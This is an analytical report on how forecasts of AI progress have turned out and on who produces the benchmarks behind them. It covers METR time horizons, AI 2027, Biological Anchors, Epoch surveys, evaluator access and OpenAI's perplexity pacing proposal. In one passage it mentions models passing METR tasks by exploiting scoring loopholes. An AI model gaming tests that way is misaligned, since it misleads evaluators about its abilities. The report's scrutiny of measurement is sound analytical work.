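Another sign of a temporary change is an input that grows quickly because it started from almost nothing. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the earlier speed-up in METR's horizons would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. If that share rises from 1 percent to 50 percent while total compute grows fivefold, compute for reinforcement learning grows 250-fold. If total compute grows fivefold again the next year, compute for reinforcement learning can grow at most tenfold, even if developers use all their compute for it.

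Spending on agents has the same limit. At October's growth rate of 62 percent a month, the median OpenAI researcher would be using nearly $800,000 worth of agents a day within another year. If progress stays fast after this spending slows, the agents must be getting better at research or quickly getting cheaper to run.

A deliberate slowdown would spoil the comparison. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for one in September, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that it won't happen. If companies did slow down in 2027, a flatter index would not show that the feedback was weak, and forecasters would need to know how much compute and agent time the companies left unused.

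## How trend forecasts and analogy forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts from November 2026 until at least 2027. But forecasters have used the same methods for years, and enough of their earlier predictions have reached their target dates to compare the results.

### Extending METR's line

A forecaster using METR's original figures of March 2025 would have started from 50 minutes and doubled it every seven months. Models from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but METR had measured only a few of them. The table extends both trends from February 2025.

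| Date | Seven-month line | 3.5-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 6.7 hours | 53 hours | About 40 hours |

The last estimate is the working week that Faisal reports. After 21 months, the seven-month line was too low by a factor of six. The 3.5-month line did very well, but in 2025 a forecaster had little reason to trust such a short record over the longer one. METR has also changed its tasks twice since then, so the estimates aren't all on the same scale.

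The forecast date also depends on the rate chosen. The line with a seven-month doubling time reaches one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, within the five years that METR predicted in 2025. A line that starts from 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months reaches it in mid-2027.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The long-run growth rate implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, and gave a 20 percent chance that the true figure would be above roughly 40 hours.

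Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She also argued on Planned Obsolescence, without relying on the trend, that most projects that take a person many months consist of pieces that take a few weeks. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore divide up much larger projects and finish them, though she expected this to work only partly.

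If the longest horizon is now about 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her revised forecast is so far too high by a factor of 2.5. METR could still report a longer horizon before the end of December. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50 percent horizon of years to decades for the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

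Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks better. She predicted a top score of 169 by December. The leading model scored 154 in January, and adding a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year gives almost exactly her figure. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project gave the current score as 161, about halfway from 154 to 169.

She also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. That now seems very unlikely. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

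### AI 2027 and other scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It combines extrapolated trends with a model of AI speeding up its own development, and it includes numbers so that people can check it.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast.

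The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. Horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published chart, which contained an error.

A computational physicist who read the model's code in 2025 had a deeper objection, to a curve that carried about 40 percent of the forecast's weight. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median date for superhuman coding was still 2035. The physicist also complained that the forecasters had barely justified the 10 percent figure and had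 allowed no uncertainty in it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, accepted some of the criticism, and a later version allowed for uncertainty in the figure.

The good grade for time horizons doesn't answer this objection, because a year of data is hardly enough to distinguish such a curve from steady doubling. With the model's figures, the two differ by about a fifth after one year and about 150-fold after three. The trajectory that fitted well in early 2026 also predicted an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data implies an 80 percent horizon of roughly nine hours this autumn, even using the benchmark-based estimate that he considers far too generous. If that is about right, the trajectory is now more than ten times too high.

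The scenario has done better on how much AI speeds up research. It predicted that AI would speed up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The project first graded this prediction as far behind schedule. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic now suggests the prediction was about right or too cautious, although METR estimated overall progress at one company, which is a different quantity.

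In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, from the calculation. According to the update, the scenario was most wrong about public concern about AI, which hasn't increased in the chosen survey. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI companies' work into one national project by mid-2026, which hasn't happened.

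Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), fared similarly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but AI did so in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that extended trends in compute and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027, is harder to score. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

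### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report is the best test of a forecast that uses analogy, because she kept its analogies separate from its estimate of compute growth. She estimated how much compute AGI would need from several comparisons, including the human brain and the computation that all animals' brains performed during evolution. She then estimated how fast developers' effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them.

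In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation but far off on algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch's data show an improvement of about 200 percent a year. Over five years, those rates give gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold.

The mistaken figure came from a trend in image classification. A 2020 study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, so Cotra had extended a trend from an easy problem to a hard one. She had warned readers that she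 had spent less time on this part than on any other.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate changes the forecast date. Alexander says effective compute has to grow by about 12 powers of ten in the forecast. Starting in 2020, this takes about 22 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra expected and about 12 years at the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch's data. John Crox reran a later version of the model with Epoch's numbers and got 2030 instead of 2043.

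Alexander thinks the biological comparisons held up well, though perhaps by luck. The highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, and keeping only the human brain comparison, with tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and notes that Kokotajlo kept the framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates. This objection seems fair, because nobody can check the compute requirement until someone builds AGI. Alexander's review therefore gives much stronger support to Cotra's view that compute would drive progress than to her comparison with the brain.

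Some readers of the review suspected that Cotra had, perhaps unconsciously, chosen values that gave a date that would seem respectable. Alexander replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that she had used the only available study of algorithmic progress and that almost everything else was right. One commenter answered that when she moved her forecast earlier in 2022, she changed about five assumptions, not just the rate of algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced earlier dates from the start, which is a reason to doubt the report's precision. The report gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

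Older analogies have mixed results too. Hans Moravec's comparison with the brain led him to expect human-level AI soon after 2010, which was too early, the opposite of Cotra's error. Robin Hanson's suggestion that the economy might double in weeks is much harder to judge. Doubling still takes decades, but he was describing growth after machines took over most work, so the present rate doesn't refute his argument.

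### Forecasts by judgment

Trends and analogies deserve much credit only if they produce better forecasts than people make without them. Surveys offer a rough comparison, though respondents may use either method privately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals, who predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
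|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

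These are good forecasts of test scores, except on Cybench. Epoch thinks forecasters missed there partly because some expected the test to be hard and didn't extend its existing trend. Cotra took part and finished third, although she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

Specialists did worse at forecasting what AI would let people do. Epoch cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology tasks. In Epoch's own survey, the median respondent gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and related risks to "high" in 2025, which it did.

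Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. In the same survey, the median date for full automation of human labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap could reflect slow adoption, but Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. None of these forecasts can be checked yet, but a median that moves 13 years between surveys a year apart deserves little confidence.

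### Comparing the results

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain and hardware trend | Human-level AI soon after 2010 | Hardware right, AI far too early |
| Hanson, 2008 | Farming and industry | Economy might double in weeks | Can't be graded yet |
| Cotra, 2020 | Brain, evolution and compute trends | AGI around 2050 | Compute close, algorithms much too slow, date open |
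| METR's line, March 2025 | Trend since 2019 | 6.7 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Trends and a feedback model | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | 65 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, date open |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend, adjusted upwards | 24 hours and an index of 169 by December | About 40 hours, index close to its path |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Recent pace and a view about long tasks | Over 100 hours by December | About 40 hours in November |

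Forecasts erred in both directions, depending largely on the rate of progress they assumed. Those that continued a long-run rate mostly predicted too little progress, as METR's seven-month line did, and Cotra's algorithm estimate was lower still. Those that assumed progress would keep accelerating mostly predicted too much, as *AI 2027* did in its first year and Cotra's March forecast seems to have done. Extrapolating a steady rate from recent data worked best for time horizons and the capability index. METR's results at Anthropic may be the first sign that this approach will also predict too little progress.

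The forecasts in the table are not all independent tests. Cotra made three of them, and she now works at METR, whose measurements are used to grade two of those three. Kokotajlo worked on both scenarios discussed here. The arrival of reasoning models also explains much of the error in the time-horizon forecasts, since forecasts based mainly on data from before September 2024 would have missed the faster growth that followed. A single surprise could therefore make several forecasters look too cautious at once. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

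Trend forecasts are also easier to check and cover shorter periods. Cotra predicted an index of 169 by adding a year's growth to the current index, and the same index will determine whether she was right. Progress towards AGI has no agreed scale, so a forecast based on the brain can be judged only after decades, or by critics checking its assumptions one by one. The trend forecasts look only a year or two ahead, while Moravec looked more than 20 years ahead. Many of the trends in this report would also have gone wrong over that long a period.

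Accurate predictions of benchmark scores are weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was too small to mean much. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure.

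The forecasters' dates have been much less steady than the trends. The capability index rose by about 15 points a year throughout 2026. The model behind *AI 2027* originally gave December 2028 for superhuman coding, and Lifland pushed his own estimate back to 2030. In early 2026, his median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, and in the summer he still thought 2030 looked more accurate than 2028. In November, he put the median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

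Revenue is a fairer test because it measures an economic effect and still has a trend that people can extend. Many of Epoch's respondents extended it by assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year. Part of their error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives $19 billion, well short of the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Someone reasoning from the slow spread of electricity would probably have guessed even lower.

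## Who draws the trend lines

Forecasters use figures from a handful of organisations both to make predictions and to grade them. These organisations choose the tests, decide which models to run and replace tests that become too easy. A forecaster who extends one of their trend lines also assumes they will keep making these choices in much the same way.

| Organisation | What it measures | Who pays | What it needs from developers |
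|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizons; risks from AI agents | Mostly philanthropists | Early or deep access to models; free computing credits |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, the capability index, FrontierMath | Mostly grants, plus paid work, some of it for AI companies | Public models; enough published detail to estimate compute |
| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy | Donors | Access to models without companies keeping the puzzles |
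| Artificial Analysis | An index of test scores, plus price and speed | Businesses that buy its data and services | Mostly public models |
| Stanford AI Index | A yearly collection of other people's figures | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Little directly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities that threaten security, such as hacking | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements to test models before release |
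| Developers | Test scores, success on internal tasks, pretraining loss | Themselves | Nothing, since they own the models |

These sources overlap. The Stanford AI Index takes its figures on notable models from Epoch AI, so a forecaster who finds the same compute trend in both has only one source for it. METR now runs its tests on Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

Private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project, supply most of METR's money, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to an April 2026 profile in The Indian Express. In late 2025, METR asked donors in its *Progress Report* for about $5 million for each of three lines of work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its chief executive,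 Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, says it now needs qualified people more than money.

Access still depends on the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. The middle tier sees more and doesn't need approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to redact information in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

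The terms were looser for the study that matters most to forecasters, METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted heavily.

Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds the comparison generous, because companies still decide how much access evaluators get. The field is also small. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. A bank regulator would ordinarily keep an examiner away from a bank whose board included the examiner's spouse, though the marriage doesn't show that either of them is biased.

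### Keeping a series going

METR's task update of January 2026 shows how much a series can change while keeping its name. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could pass by exploiting a loophole. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set are unchanged. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for which tasks belong, and that the update brought a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". It accepted the change because it thought the new set was better.

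Every organisation has to do something when its test wears out, and they do different things:

- METR splices. It plots its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 beside new values for later models, which assumes that an hour on the old tasks equals an hour on the new ones.
- Epoch AI links old and new tests through models that took both. This assumes that the tests measure the same ability.
- Artificial Analysis rebuilds its index and scores models again. When it did this in January 2026, the top score fell from about 73 to about 50, although no model had got worse.
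- ARC Prize starts again. Models that had nearly mastered its first set of puzzles scored almost nothing on the third.

None of these is a mistake, but only the first two produce a long line for a forecaster to extend. People extrapolate METR's and Epoch's charts partly because each organization chose to join its tests together. The criteria of sameness were an attempt to determine whether the joined parts measure the same kind of thing.

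Correcting a test can also break a series. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and its results feed into Epoch's index. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems at its 2025 launch to 43 in the new version. A chart that runs from the first scores on this tier, about 5 percent, to those of late 2026 therefore combines results from two different tests.

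Errors like these can change the shape of a trend as well as its level. If a quarter of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 75 percent. The curve then flattens at 75 however fast the models are improving, and a forecaster might mistake the flattening for a limit of AI.

### Tests that companies pay for or can influence

FrontierMath also caused the best-known dispute over who funds a test. Epoch announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, while earlier models had solved at most about 2 percent. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

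It then came out that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and could see nearly all the questions and answers. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was preparing 50 whose answers OpenAI wouldn't receive.

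When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 percent. The released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had allowed more computation, and the set of problems had changed, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But the first big jump on the FrontierMath chart came from a company that had paid for the test, could see most of the answers and ran the test itself.

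*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, criticized LMArena more broadly. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. Singh's team found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30 percent. LMArena disputed several of the figures, and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

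Private testing makes a trend line steeper when the number of versions tested grows. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error of about ten points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. If the company had submitted only three versions the year before, the highest would have been eight or nine points too high, and the difference of 11 or 12 points would look like a year's progress. Submitting 27 versions in both years would raise both ratings by about the same amount and leave the slope unchanged.

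Developers' own indices are harder to check than either test. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate a version of Epoch's index, and the steepest part of Anthropic's depends on models that outsiders can't run. Readers can only redraw the published points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude do this for METR's chart of Anthropic's models. Claude's line included a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview and faster progress after it, and its new slope was 1.63 times the old one, compared with METR's 1.9. Both lines fit the visible points reasonably well, and the data that might show which is better are private.

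Publishing more also exposes a company to more criticism. Naam built his case that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities almost entirely from OpenAI's and Google's figures, because Anthropic hadn't released comparable ones. A company can avoid such comparisons by publishing less. OpenAI wants AI labs to be required to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development, which would remove the advantage of publishing less.

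### When people act on a trend

Moore's law changed the industry it described. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. From the 1990s chip makers published shared road maps that turned the trend into a schedule. Equipment makers could plan for the same dates as their customers, and a chip maker that fell behind expected its rivals to stay on schedule.

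The schedule probably made Moore's law more reliable, because a chip maker could meet the target only by fitting more components on a chip. But a developer that wants a longer time horizon just needs a model that passes METR's tasks, which is easier than building one that is good at everything that takes a person the same time.

Developers want longer time horizons. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and most of METR's tasks are checkable, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Training aimed at such tasks may produce real skill at checkable software work, higher scores without much skill, or some of both.

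One way to tell these apart is to change the tasks. If developers had only taught their models to pass the old tasks, the newest models should have done worse on the new set. But in METR's January estimates, all five 2025 models measured on both sets had longer horizons on the new one, from 7 percent longer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55 percent longer for GPT-5. However, the added tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, so a model trained on similar problems would have had an advantage on both sets.

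The judgment tasks of November 2026 were a harder test, because developers have no automatic way to score such work during training. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America quotes, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. On this evidence, competition to score well on the chart probably makes future scores easier to predict from past ones, but makes the scores less useful for predicting how well models do work that can't be scored automatically.

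Investment can also keep a trend going. The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is ending or speeding up. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips partly because they hope the trend will continue, and that spending helps it continue.

This support could fail quickly. If a few disappointing models persuaded investors that progress was slowing, they might pay for fewer data centres, which would slow it further. A trend that depends on confidence may therefore have fewer small deviations than other trends but a greater risk of a large break. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but it is a reason to be careful about applying an error formula based on chemical prices here, since investors don't decide how much polystyrene to make by looking at a chart of its past prices.

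Publicity can also slow a trend. If governments or developers believe a steep forecast and are alarmed enough to limit training, the forecast will be wrong.

### OpenAI's measure for pacing

OpenAI has proposed a limit of this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 and asked other developers to publish theirs. He wants them to agree on a level that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI systems better, for example with a successor to reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

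Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in a scaling law. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, log-perplexity can be converted into the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model gave to the actual next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
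| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that he can't name in advance |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. From 0.76, it would reach Pachocki's next window in five to six months at the new rate and in about three years at the old one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to AI doing the research, whereas METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

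The measure has an advantage over benchmarks. Every model since GPT-3.5 has been tested on the same text, a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, so nobody has had to combine results from different tests. But the series can't go back to GPT-2 or GPT-3, because Pachocki thinks predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of models with their training data.

The main weakness of perplexity as a measure is that it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizons grew about 60-fold, largely through reasoning and reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would have done almost nothing to slow that growth. Pachocki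 admits the gap and proposes using other measurements as well.

Part of the flat stretch may also come from how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Suppose a model gives the first half of a word a probability of 0.8 and the second half 0.5. If each half is a token, the average loss is 0.46 per token. If the whole word is one token, its probability is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92, although the prediction is equally good. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

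Nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, and the line will flatten as models approach that floor. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability. If so, the chart would seem to show progress slowing when abilities were growing fastest.

If perplexity were used as a limit, companies would also want a high number rather than the low one they want when they advertise it. A company could raise its number by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or by choosing harder text for the test. Common rules about the text would help with the second problem but not the first.

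So far the proposal is OpenAI's alone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither the post nor early press coverage described any other developer as agreeing, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other labs. Cotra welcomed the release and urged other companies to follow. Mowshowitz argues that they should, even if the numbers can't yet be compared between companies, because each company's progress relative to its own earlier models is the most useful part. For now, though, outsiders can't check the text or the scores.

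### Restraint and independence

The organisations that produce the most influential trend lines are often more cautious about them than their readers. Cotra wrote that she didn't "take the specific number literally" for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that the projected trends don't account for real-world factors or changes in how fast compute grows. METR also releases the data behind its chart, so ErnestScribbler could rerun the analysis.

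METR has published results that fit poorly with its own chart. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who were 19 percent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. A later trial suggested a speed-up of roughly 20 percent. METR then called the method unreliable in its *Progress Report* (2026). Some programmers had refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the true gain was probably larger. Others were running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

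Epoch AI has a similar record. It corrected FrontierMath in public, and Mowshowitz notes that Epoch's recent reviews of common benchmarks found severe problems in some of them. Epoch also gives an interval for each score on its index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which spans almost half a year's progress at the recent rate.

This is good evidence that METR and Epoch are honest about their measurements, but readers often ignore the caveats. The Indian Express reports that some chief executives have changed strategy in case AI replaces whole departments, though METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do. Caution also can't make up for missing data, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

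AI developers' own figures are suspect because a company benefits from a steep trend line when it is raising money and from a shallow one when it faces limits on its training. An independent body that ran the same tests on every company's models, including unreleased ones, would avoid much of this problem. METR staff contributed to the AEF-1 standard, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators, but the standard is voluntary, so companies don't have to give evaluators access.

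Outside evaluators can more easily do without AI companies' money than without their cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute is government-funded but relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. METR also needs access to the companies' models, and a company that disliked a result could offer less access next time. Mother Jones reports that state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress are slowly producing requirements for independent audits. Until such rules take effect, a company can interrupt an outside group's series of measurements on its unreleased models by withdrawing access.
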